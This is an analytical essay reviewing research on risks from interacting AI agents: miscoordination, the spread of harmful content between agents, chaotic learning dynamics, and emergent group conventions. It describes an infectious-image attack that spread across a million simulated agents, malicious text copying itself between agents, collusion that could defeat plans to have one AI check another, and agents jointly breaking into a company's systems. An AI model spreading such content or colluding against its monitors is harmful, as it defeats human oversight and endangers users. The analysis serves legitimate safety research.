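The remaining experiment is the report's only case of miscoordination. Two language models each drive a car on a two-lane road when an ambulance comes up behind them. The researchers trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples as questions and answers, and people checked them.

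In each run, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described a simulated road scene in words. Each driver then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the two actions conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%). Two GPT-3.5 models without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 62% to 88% and 1% to 17%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

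It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the clash of conventions. Unlike the ordinary models, the specialised ones had also had extra training, which might itself have made them worse drivers. The researchers could have separated these effects by also pairing American models with each other and Indian models with each other. If those pairs had rarely failed, the mismatch would be the cause.

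The result is also unsurprising, since anyone who had read both sets of rules could have predicted the blocked road. Each car gains if both move left or both move right, and loses if they choose different sides. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and say it may not reflect real driving, which involves complicated sensors and continuous steering. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025, and they expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and reasoning about one another.

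The experiment does support an argument for testing agents together. Each model could pass a driving test in its own country, and neither test would show that the two block the road when they meet. This is emergence in the weakest sense, because the blocked road is a property of the pair. But the experiment has no feedback loop, no network beyond a single connection and no threshold, so it shows very little about complex systems. The overview table also lists it under selection pressures, presumably because training gave the models their habits. This fits only the broad definition, since nothing in the experiment reproduced, competed or went out of use.

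A version with many cars could test an idea from complexity science. Suppose that a share x of the cars moves left for ambulances, the rest move right, and cars meet at random. Two cars then clash with probability 2x(1 − x), which rises smoothly to one half when the conventions are equally common. Now suppose that drivers copy whichever habit has been working better. If a successful meeting is worth 1 and a clash 0, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory becomes

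dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

so moving left takes over if more than half the cars start with that habit, and dies out if fewer than half do. Near the halfway point, a handful of cars could decide which convention everybody ends up with. Researchers could look for this tipping point by running 100 language models and changing the starting mixture. The models might not copy one another as the equation assumes, so the result could come out differently.

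### What should change

Hammond and colleagues list five implications for safety, seven for governance and six for ethics. The main one for safety is that aligning each agent separately is not enough, a point the Center for AI Safety's 2022 course had also made. They also warn that plans to have one AI system check another depend on the two not colluding, and say that tests for dangerous abilities should include other agents. They argue for these points largely from game theory. They draw on complexity science for the warning that small faults, each tolerable alone, may compound through feedback between agents.

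Some of the report's governance proposals make little sense without complexity science. In the section on dynamics, Hammond and colleagues suggest compulsory pauses when a system's behaviour crosses a threshold, limits on how much agents may learn at once and how many may interact, and controls on whether models update at the same time. Stock exchanges already use automatic pauses, which work like the invented ten-minute wait for purchasing agents. Hammond and colleagues also propose "ecosystem graphs", which record how datasets, models and products depend on one another. A regulator could use one to find a model whose failure would affect hundreds of products.

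Testing agents together would require rival developers to cooperate, but they may be unwilling to reveal commercially sensitive information. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help, for instance through AI safety institutes. They also discuss liability, which could be hard to assign if neither the user nor the developer of an agent could reasonably have expected the harm.

In the section on collusion, Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 paper as showing that a larger tick size (the smallest step by which a price can change) can obstruct collusion between algorithms. In the governance section, they cite the same paper for the claim that reducing the tick size may make collusion less attractive. They do not reconcile the two claims, so the recommendation to reduce tick size needs checking before anyone acts on it.

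Several of the ethical problems, most clearly privacy, involve accumulation more than complexity. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that a system reveals no more than an amount ε about any one person. Under the simplest rule for combining such guarantees, ten such systems together reveal at most 10ε. That is a real problem for the person concerned, but one can work out the total from the parts. The discussion of echo chambers makes better use of feedback. If one AI agent recommends news and another recommends social media posts, each may respond to beliefs the other has helped to shape, and the user's views may harden faster than they would with either alone. Hammond and colleagues also worry that people with stronger agents will exploit people with weaker ones, and that responsibility will become hard to assign when many systems contribute to a decision.

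### Overlapping categories and missing tests

Other researchers soon began to use the report. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion among cooperating agents, cites it. So does *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which credits Hammond and colleagues with "seven distinct risk factors". Hammond and colleagues claimed less, describing their categories as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive".

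The report's risk factors overlap. Phase transitions appear under both network effects and destabilising dynamics. A malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent is both a network effect and a security problem. Hammond and colleagues give an example involving three factors, in which private information starts a conflict, the agents' reactions escalate it and a lack of trust prevents them from ending it.

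Overlap does little harm in a checklist, because noticing a danger twice is better than missing it. It is more of a problem when measuring how much each factor contributes to accidents, because the same event could count under several headings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, also separates risk factors from failures. It lists only the factors with the strongest evidence for agents that a single organisation controls, and links each to the failures it makes possible. A shorter list like this is probably more useful to a manager, but it could leave out new dangers that have little evidence so far.

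Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), at the Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, make a different criticism in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They call the work of Hammond and colleagues the closest to their own but describe its categorisation as simple. They say they generalise many of its risks, add new ones and concentrate on harm to large parts of society. The distinction is fair, since a multi-agent failure such as two cars blocking an ambulance is hardly systemic. Darius and colleagues also use complexity science more explicitly, by applying an existing classification of types of emergence. But they identify risks partly by constructing scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system, and even a plausible scenario is not evidence that the events in it are likely.

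Hammond and colleagues do not estimate likelihoods either. They say that finding out how probable and severe the risks are will require better evaluation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does analyse how likely different failures are for agents within one organisation, but leaves the organisation to assess the consequences. Its task is easier because it concentrates on unreliable models more than deceptive ones.

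Some of the risk factors are easier to test than others. Researchers could test network effects by keeping the same agents and changing which ones communicate with each other. They could test destabilising dynamics by changing how fast the agents learn, and commitment by giving some groups of agents a way to make binding promises. In each case they could count the failures. But an experiment with many copies of a leading model would be expensive, and its results might not carry over to the real world.

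Hammond and colleagues concede that emergent agency remains "challenging to test using contemporary systems, even in toy settings", and that existing methods of detecting emergence need a lot of computing power and have not yet proved useful. But their definition of a group's goal suggests an experiment. Researchers could predict what a group of agents will do next from a supposed shared goal, and separately from the instructions given to each agent. If the predictions from the shared goal were more accurate in new situations, that would be some evidence that the group has that goal.

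## How do network spread and unstable learning produce risk among AI agents?

Of the seven risk factors in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, network effects and destabilising dynamics are supported by the most mathematics. Hammond and colleagues expect networks to change as AI agents take over work from people. The networks may become much larger because developers can copy software easily. Messages may also travel faster and along more routes, because AI agents act faster than people and a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner.

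### How harmful content spreads

The simplest model of a disease that leaves no immunity also works for harmful content, such as a malicious instruction, that passes from agent to agent:

dp/dt = βp(1 − p) − γp

Here p is the share of agents that carry the content, and t is time in rounds of conversation. A carrier would infect others at rate β if none of them had the content yet, and carriers get rid of it at rate γ. The factor 1 − p appears because infecting a carrier again changes nothing.

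At the start, 1 − p is close to 1, so the outbreak grows if β is greater than γ and dies out otherwise. A growing outbreak levels off when p reaches 1 − γ/β. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, 80% of the agents end up as carriers. Raising γ to 0.5 would end the outbreak, even if agents were just as easy to infect.

Early on, such outbreaks are easy to miss. Suppose that no carrier recovers and that each infects one new agent per round. The number of carriers doubles every round, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the content reaches a million agents in about 20 rounds. After ten rounds it has reached only about a thousand of them, or 0.1%. An alarm that goes off when 1% of agents behave oddly would sound in round 14, six rounds before the end. (If carriers pick their partners at random, some contacts are wasted on agents that already have the content. About 65% of the million would then carry it after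 20 rounds, and about 98% after 22.)

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, tested whether AI agents can spread content in this way. They simulated up to a million copies of LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles text and images, and gave each copy a role and a limited memory. In every round they paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asked a question and the other answered. They planted a harmful image with a single agent. Agents that carried the image produced harmful questions and answers, and could pass it on when they asked a question. Without further action by the attacker, nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds.

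Doubling would have been quicker, but on average only half of the carriers ask a question in any round. Gu and colleagues therefore halve the first term of the equation:

dp/dt = (β/2)p(1 − p) − γp

where β is now the chance that a questioner infects its partner. The outbreak dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. With perfect transmission and no recovery, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

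The equation only roughly describes the largest simulation. If the number of carriers multiplies by 1.5 each round, one carrier leads on average to fewer than 300,000 in 31 rounds. The simulated outbreak spread faster than that, so it must have differed from the ideal model in some way. The threshold is more useful than the predicted speed, because developers can measure its two quantities and use it as a target for any defence. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets it.

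Here complexity science supplies a method, since the image might have faded out after a few conversations. But random pairing makes spread easy. An agent that handles a company's invoices may talk to only a handful of others. The million agents were also copies of one model, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. If only a share s of the agents were vulnerable, the original equation would become

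dp/dt = βp(s − p) − γp

and the outbreak would die out whenever βs was no more than γ. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2, it could not grow if 40% of agents or fewer were vulnerable. Vaccination works in the same way, since a disease can stop spreading before everyone is immune.

Attacks can spread between agents without images. Hammond and colleagues describe one experiment in which false information planted in a single agent spread through group chats, and another in which malicious text copied itself from agent to agent.

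### When a few more links matter

Agents may also change who they are connected to. They might prefer dealing with other AI systems because they respond quickly and cost little, which could give AI systems a more central role than anyone intended. Hammond and colleagues mention a harmless case in which bots meant to improve discussions on an online forum ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the people.

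Such changes can be gradual and still have a sudden effect. Suppose that a very large number of agents have links placed at random, with an average of k links each. The share S that belongs to the largest connected group satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−kS)

If k is below 1, the only solution is zero, meaning that the network consists of small separate clusters. At 1.1 links per agent, the largest cluster contains about 18% of all agents, and at 2 it contains about 80%. This phase transition affects how far harmful content could travel. Real links are not random, so the actual threshold would be different, but the result supports Hammond and colleagues' warning that a developer's update might accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of applications.

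The most important connections may also be hard to identify. Hammond and colleagues point out that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or most heavily loaded.

### Facts lost in rewriting

Content can also become less accurate as it spreads, even without an attacker. In one of the report's new experiments, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as a humorous style or one for teenagers. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at first to below 60% by the eighth rewrite.

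If each rewrite kept the same fraction r of the correct answers, then

0.96 × r⁸ = 0.60

and r is about 0.943, so each step lost roughly 6% of what remained. An editor might accept that loss in a single article. The damage comes from repeating it.

Hammond and colleagues' heading for the experiment refers to the spread of "falsities and bias", but the test does not distinguish false statements from missing ones. A humorous version for teenagers may just leave out a date or a name. The experiment also had no human writers for comparison, and people who rewrote one another's work eight times would lose facts too. Hammond and colleagues mention better evidence of bias from a similar experiment by other researchers, in which repeated transmission strengthened gender stereotypes.

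The rewriting experiment is weak evidence about complex systems because its versions form a chain, each depending only on the one before. A single model that rewrote its own work eight times would presumably have lost as much. In a real network, the effect of a mistake would also depend on where it was made. A mistake at the first step could reach every website that copies from that version, while one at the eighth might reach nobody.

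A chain of agents that delegate work to one another may distort instructions in the same way, so the person at the start might get a competent answer to the wrong question.

### Failing together without contact

Agents can also fail at the same time without exchanging messages. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so many products may run on the same models and share their flaws. Hammond and colleagues treat a widely used model as a network hub. A faulty update to it could affect products from unrelated companies.

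Shared flaws do not have to change the average number of failures. Suppose that N agents each fail with probability q on a given day, and that the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ. The average number of failures is Nq whatever the correlation, but the variance is

Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, an average of ten fail per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, so a day with 20 failures is very rare. A correlation of only 0.1 between failures raises the standard deviation to about 32. If the agents always fail together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. A hospital with enough staff to cover for 20 broken agents would cope with independent failures but be overwhelmed when all the agents failed together, although the average is the same. Shared causes create the same problem for layered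 safeguards, but here the failures occur across a whole economy.

Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of underlying models, releasing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. But variety is hard to judge from the outside, because models from competing companies learn from much of the same text, and some may learn from one another's output. Buying from two companies therefore does not guarantee independent failures. A buyer can test for this by giving both models the same tasks and counting how often they make the same mistake.

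Variety can also make coordination harder. In the report's driving experiment, two ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 rarely blocked the ambulance, while models that had learned different countries' rules usually did. Identical agents may work together more easily because they act alike, which is also why they fail together. A city might reasonably want all its driving agents to follow one convention for emergency vehicles but use several different models to recognise a siren.

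### Two learners that chase each other

The agents in the examples so far can cause problems even if their behavior never changes. Learning adds another difficulty. A program learning to play against an unchanging opponent is looking for a fixed best strategy, but if the opponent is also learning, the best strategy changes as the opponent does.

The smallest example has two players, who choose the numbers x and y. The first player wins xy, and the second loses the same amount. The equilibrium is for both to choose zero. At each step, both players adjust their numbers in the direction that would have paid better against the other's latest choice:

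x ← x + ηy

y ← y − ηx

The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment. The square of the new distance from equilibrium is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η at 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, in 100 steps. The players circle the equilibrium about one and a half times and move away from it as they go. Each adjustment would be an improvement if the other player stayed still.

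Small changes to the procedure can stop or slow the spiral. If the second player waits to see the first player's new number before adjusting, the two keep circling but no longer drift outwards. Smaller steps slow the drift. With η at 0.01, 1,000 steps involve the same total amount of adjustment, but the distance grows by only about 5%.

Forgetting is more effective. Suppose that both players shrink their numbers by 1% before each adjustment, with η back at 0.1. Each step then multiplies the distance by

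√(0.99² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

and after 100 steps it has fallen to about 61% of what it was. This works partly because the equilibrium happens to be at zero, which is where forgetting pulls the players.

The example gives some support to a proposal in the 2025 report that regulators might control whether important AI models update at the same time. But it does not show that simultaneous updates are always worse. Whether they are worse would depend on the game and how the agents learn.

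Cycles are sometimes harmless, but they can undermine rules that rely on players' behavior settling down. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is meant to make it safe for everyone to bid what the item is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that when automated bidders learn from one another, their bids may never settle at those true values. The auction would then fail to produce the honest bids it was designed for, even if no bidder intended to cheat.

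### Chaos in random games

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied how common this is in games with many possible moves. (Doyne Farmer is the physicist whom Newman quoted on the theory of complex systems.) They pointed out that children soon learn to draw at noughts and crosses, but nobody has found the ideal game of chess, so they doubted that players of complicated games would find an equilibrium.

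They gave each of two players 50 moves, filled in the payoffs at random and kept them fixed. Each player gives every move a score Qᵢ and chooses it with probability

xᵢ = e^(bQᵢ) / Σₖ e^(bQₖ)

The larger b is, the more strongly a player favours moves that have scored well. After each step, the player multiplies each move's old score by 1 − a and adds what that move would have earned on average against the opponent's current strategy, so a measures how quickly old scores lose weight. Economists have found that such rules describe human learning in simple games fairly well.

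Some pairs of players settled down, some cycled, and others became chaotic. Learning was most stable when one player's gain was the other's loss and memories were short, and least stable when their payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the most chaotic cases, players could favor a move for a while and then play it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' total winnings had quiet periods and sudden bursts, as financial markets do.

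Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are impossible to learn by any method, because the players' behaviour is too irregular to predict from past data. Their conjecture goes well beyond their simulations, which used one learning rule.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer extended the model to larger groups in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). The players' behavior depended on their memories and on how closely their interests aligned.

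| Players' interests | Short memory | Long memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed | They settle at a single point | Mostly chaos, with some cycles |
| Shared | They settle at a single point | They settle at one of several points, depending on where they start |

Purely competitive games with two players are a special case because any amount of forgetting is enough to make the players' learning settle. The two learners that spiralled outwards had perfect memories. A little forgetting is not enough when there are three or more players.

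For payoffs that are unrelated between players, Sanders and colleagues derived an exact boundary. A group of n players with a very large number of moves can settle only if

a/b > √(e(n − 1))

where e is about 2.718. This gives the following thresholds, on the paper's scale for payoffs:

| Number of players | a/b needed for learning to settle |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 4.95 |
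| 100 | 16.4 |

To keep learning stable, a hundred players therefore need about ten times as much forgetting as two, relative to how strongly they favour successful moves. Hammond and colleagues cite this work for their claim that chaos can become the norm as the number of agents grows. The claim is fair if the agents compete and have long memories. If their interests agree, adding players makes it more likely that the group has several stable outcomes it could settle into, which is a different problem. For any finite number of players, though, fast enough forgetting restores stability.

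Most of the evidence for large groups is mathematical. Ten players with ten moves each would need a table of 100 billion payoffs, so the simulations stopped at five players with four moves each. For five players, the theory predicted instability over a wider range than the simulations showed. Sanders and colleagues attributed this gap to the small number of moves, and found that theory and simulation agreed better for two players as the number of moves rose. They also said that further calculations confirmed that most of the unsettled behaviour was chaos, but they did not present them.

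The random payoffs are a bigger limitation, because a slight change of plan in these games can lead to an entirely unrelated reward. In most real markets, a slightly higher price leads to slightly fewer sales, and people write rules to make one another more predictable. Sanders and colleagues have shown how randomly drawn games typically behave, but the games that matter to AI safety may not be typical.

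### How exploration can ruin cooperation

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied games with more structure. They asked what happens when learners adjust how much they explore, meaning how often they try moves that do not currently look best. Their rule is the standard equation of evolutionary game theory with one extra term:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(fᵢ − f̄) − δ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)]

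The extra term pulls the player back towards trying everything equally often, and δ, the exploration rate, sets its strength. For small learning steps, the two papers on chaos use the same rule, with δ equal to a/b. The three papers therefore provide less independent support for one another than three papers with different rules would.

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that these learners always settle when they play "potential games", in which a single quantity tracks every player's incentive to change. The proof covers any number of players, even if they learn at different rates, so adding agents does not always make learning more chaotic.

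Even when agents' learning settles, the outcome can be bad. In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt either a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which each can catch alone. With the paper's payoffs, they earn 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1.5 each if both hunt the hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Two players who trust each other and rarely experiment will keep hunting the stag.

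Now suppose that both explore at the same rate δ and hunt the stag with probability x. They are in equilibrium when

ln[x/(1 − x)] = (2.5x − 1.5)/δ

At an exploration rate of 0.36, one solution has both players cooperating by hunting the stag about 85% of the time. That solution disappears when the rate reaches about 0.363, and at 0.37 the only one left has them hunting the stag about 2% of the time.

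Reducing the exploration afterwards doesn't return the players to hunting the stag. Once both hunt hares, neither gains by going after the stag alone, so they keep earning 1.5 each. Similarly, researchers saw both free-flowing and jammed traffic at the same density on the circuit in Nagoya. Leonardos and Piliouras also showed that one player can cause the switch alone by exploring enough.

Hammond and colleagues cite this paper for its proof that exploration can cause unlimited losses, but the same theorem shows that exploration can also bring unlimited gains. In another of the paper's games, the safer choice is also the more rewarding one, and a period of exploration moves the players from the worse outcome to the better one. Where the players prefer different outcomes, the result can depend on when and how much each explores.

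In these equations, making agents forget faster is the same change as making them explore more. In the Stag Hunt, a developer who speeds up forgetting to prevent chaotic learning may therefore push the agents past a tipping point into a worse arrangement. At very high rates of forgetting, the agents settle only because they choose almost at random.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator. An investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion.

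The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, soon began passing the contracts to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

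The 9% rule made a feedback loop possible, because it treated trading volume as a sign that there were buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If the fast traders then doubled the volume by reselling to one another, it would try to sell 1,800, although nobody new wanted to buy. The rule could not have caused runaway selling alone. For the loop to keep growing without outside help, each contract sold would have had to set off about ten further trades, since

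0.09 × (1 + 10.1) ≈ 1

The fall in prices also spread through a network. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the falling E-minis and sold shares, which pushed share prices down too. Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues compared detailed trading records from the day of the crash with those from the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

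That finding supports testing agents in groups. A regulator who examined one of the fast programs on an ordinary day would have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash. The danger came from what the other participants were doing at the time.

If the fast traders went on trading as usual during the crash, they were not adapting to one another as the players in Galla and Farmer's games do. The crash is good evidence that automated agents with fixed rules can form a damaging loop, but it is weak evidence that learning agents become chaotic. Hammond and colleagues group both problems under destabilising dynamics, which makes the historical support for chaos look stronger than it is.

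Trading stopped temporarily that day, a precedent for the compulsory pauses that Hammond and colleagues propose. A pause is especially useful against a rule like the 9% one, because after a minute without trades, 9% of the volume is zero and the program sells nothing.

### From small games to language models

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no observed cases of chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems. Most research on such dynamics had used small, abstract games and simple learners. In one of the few exceptions they knew of, a researcher connected GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in a loop and found that their outputs could be stable or unstable depending on what they started with.

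There was more direct evidence for network spread than for chaos. Gu and colleagues measured spread among agents that ran on a real multimodal model, and the rewriting experiment measured the loss of facts with GPT-3.5. For chaos, the 2025 report bases its argument on results from game theory and physics, but has no measurements of AI agents like those it warns about.

The theory does not transfer easily to language models. A language model does not choose from a list of 50 moves, and its output usually involves some randomness, whereas chaos is strictly defined only for systems without randomness. Many models also stop learning once their developers release them, but an agent can still adapt in a looser sense, since it may keep notes or earlier conversations and consult them before it acts. This memory might work like the fading scores in Galla and Farmer's model, but that is a guess that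 needs testing.

Researchers could test for chaos by having a group of agents set prices in a simulated market with the randomness switched off, then running the market again with one starting price changed by a penny. If the prices soon bore no relation to those in the first run, that would be evidence of chaos. The researchers should compare prices rather than messages, because two agents can word the same decision differently. They could then vary the number of agents and the length of their memories. Sanders and colleagues' results from random games imply that long memories and more competitors should make the prices less likely to settle. If the prices settled anyway, those results would be a poor guide to how language models behave.

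Memory also affects contagion. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, an agent recovered when newer images pushed the harmful one out of its memory, so agents with longer memories recovered more slowly. Users want agents that remember more, but if both results carry over to real agents, longer memory would make harmful content last longer and competition less stable.

Hammond and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of such tests by training smaller models to stand in for larger ones within a limited setting. Researchers would have to check that the smaller model reacts to other agents as the larger one does, which is harder than checking that both give the same answers when tested alone.

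## What have experiments and incidents shown about groups of AI agents?

Researchers have tested two more of the 2025 report's risk factors, selection pressures and emergent agency, on language models. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents worked together to break into a company's systems, which gave investigators a case from outside the laboratory.

### A small advantage over many generations

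Selection can change a population even if none of its members changes. Suppose that half of a large population of agents follows a strategy that earns 10% more than its only rival, and that each strategy's share of the next generation is proportional to what it earned in this one. The ratio between the two shares then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. After ten generations it is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59

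so the better strategy has 2.59/3.59, or about 72%, of the population. A strategy that started with only 1% would need about 48 generations to reach half. It would spread just as fast if it earned its extra 10% by deceiving customers.

The calculation is reliable only for large populations. With 12 agents split evenly, the better strategy should gain about 0.3 agents in the first generation. If successors were drawn at random, weighted by earnings, luck alone would typically change its count by about 1.7 agents.

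*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that real AI agents will meet the conditions for evolution. Agents vary because their models and prompts differ, they can pass behaviour on to later agents, and people will keep the agents that do their tasks best.

### Generosity among copies of one model

Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair may give some of its units to the other, who receives twice as much. If every agent always gave everything, the average holding after 12 rounds would be 30,720 units. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never return a gift directly. An agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation, and each donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round and a little about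 how earlier partners behaved.

After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. This selection is much harsher than proportional growth, because a strategy that half the agents followed, and that reliably earned 10% more, would take all six surviving places in a single generation.

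Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three runs but not in the other two. OpenAI's GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then collapsed.

The two researchers suspect that a group will fail if it starts below some threshold of generosity. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away on average 50%, 53% and 54% of what they had, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. This is consistent with a threshold, but even if early generosity made no difference, the two failures would have had the two lowest starting levels by chance one time in ten. A better test would start many runs at chosen levels of generosity.

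It is also unclear how much selection contributed to Claude's success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Let z be the average share that agents give away, zₛ the survivors' average and zₙ the newcomers'. If survivors keep their habits, the average changes from one generation to the next by

(zₛ − z) + (zₙ − zₛ)/2

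Selection accounts for part of the change in giving between generations, and the newcomers' rewriting accounts for the rest. Suppose agents give 50% on average, survivors give 51% and newcomers give 57%. The next generation will give 54%, but selection accounts for only one of the four extra points. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in only six of the ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule out a bias in the rewriting. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this by adding a comparison group without selection. Its agents also do not know the rules of their market, so they cannot plan around them.

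In another version of the donor game, agents could give up some of their own resources to destroy some of a recipient's. Gemini agents did this in about 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents seem to have done somewhat better with the option than without it, although they used it only about four times in 7,200 encounters (0.06%). The threat of losing resources may have been enough to cause the improvement, but it could also be luck, because there were five runs and their results varied a great deal.

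All three models date from 2024, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest. The finding that cooperation depends on the model has held up better. *Not a Monolith* (2026) describes similar differences among leading models from different Chinese laboratories, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends research on how cooperation evolves to newer models from more than one provider. Repeating the donor game with a current GPT model would show whether it still becomes less generous. This would probably be affordable, since one of the original Claude runs cost about $10.

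There is some newer evidence about reputation. In the simplest theory, donors who refuse to help known free-riders can keep cooperation going if

qb > c

where c is what a gift costs, b is what it is worth to the recipient, and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. In the donor game b is twice c, so donors would have to know the record more than half the time. Donors who help everybody are a hidden weakness. While there are no free-riders, they earn as much as the more careful donors, but if they take over, free-riders can move in. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players' actions in three-player games, and found them tolerant of players who helped those with bad reputations. Background information made the models stricter, but in most cases their judgements would still, in theory, have let free-riders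 in.

### When does a group do more than its members?

A group-level capability is something that a group can do and none of its members could do alone. Success by a group is not enough to establish one. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, and they work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

When ten separate attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, a group that communicates and divides the work but also succeeds 65% of the time has done no better. Similarly, attributing a goal to the group is justified only if that goal predicts the group's behaviour better than the members' own goals and instructions do.

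Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli looked for group behaviour in a simpler setting in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025). In each population, 24 agents met in random pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five games, and their prompts did not mention a wider group. Populations of all four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a single letter, all but the oldest Llama within 15 rounds. Larger populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

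In a version with only the letters Q and M, an agent that matched its partner in its first game almost always kept its letter, and one that failed to match almost always switched. If agents followed that rule perfectly, two that disagreed would swap letters, and the number using each letter would never change. Agreement across the group therefore has to come from longer memories and from exceptions to the rule.

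The exceptions also favoured one letter. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but by the third game they chose it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed with both, went back to M 85% of the time. With the opposite history, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. As M became more common, choosing it succeeded more often, which led agents to choose it even more.

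Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test for bias in groups as well as in single agents. Testing an agent with no history would miss this bias. But the researchers traced it by recording how one agent responds to different histories, so a thorough enough test of that agent would have found it. The bias was already in the model, and interactions in the group produced the histories that brought it out. This is emergence in a fairly weak sense, but it is still a practical problem because nobody can test an agent with every history it might have.

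The researchers then introduced agents that always used the letter the rest of the population had rejected. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure was a single agent in a Llama 3 population of 48, and the highest was a majority, 16 agents out of 24. One Llama 3.1 population gave up the weaker letter without any dissenters. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. The models' figures are not strictly comparable with each other, because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and a different time limit. Even so, a threshold measured on one model is a poor guide to another.

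In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such results show emergence. In the classic version of this game, players who match discard their other words, which makes agreement more likely. The language models' training data may also have described the game, so the models may be repeating its known outcome. Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that more work is needed, but that their preliminary results support genuine group effects.

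Leakage could explain why the agents agree. It explains the details less convincingly, because an article about the game would not teach a model that M should beat Q, or that one dissenter can be enough. Researchers could settle more of the dispute with a game whose outcome the models could not have read about.

### A measurement of coordination

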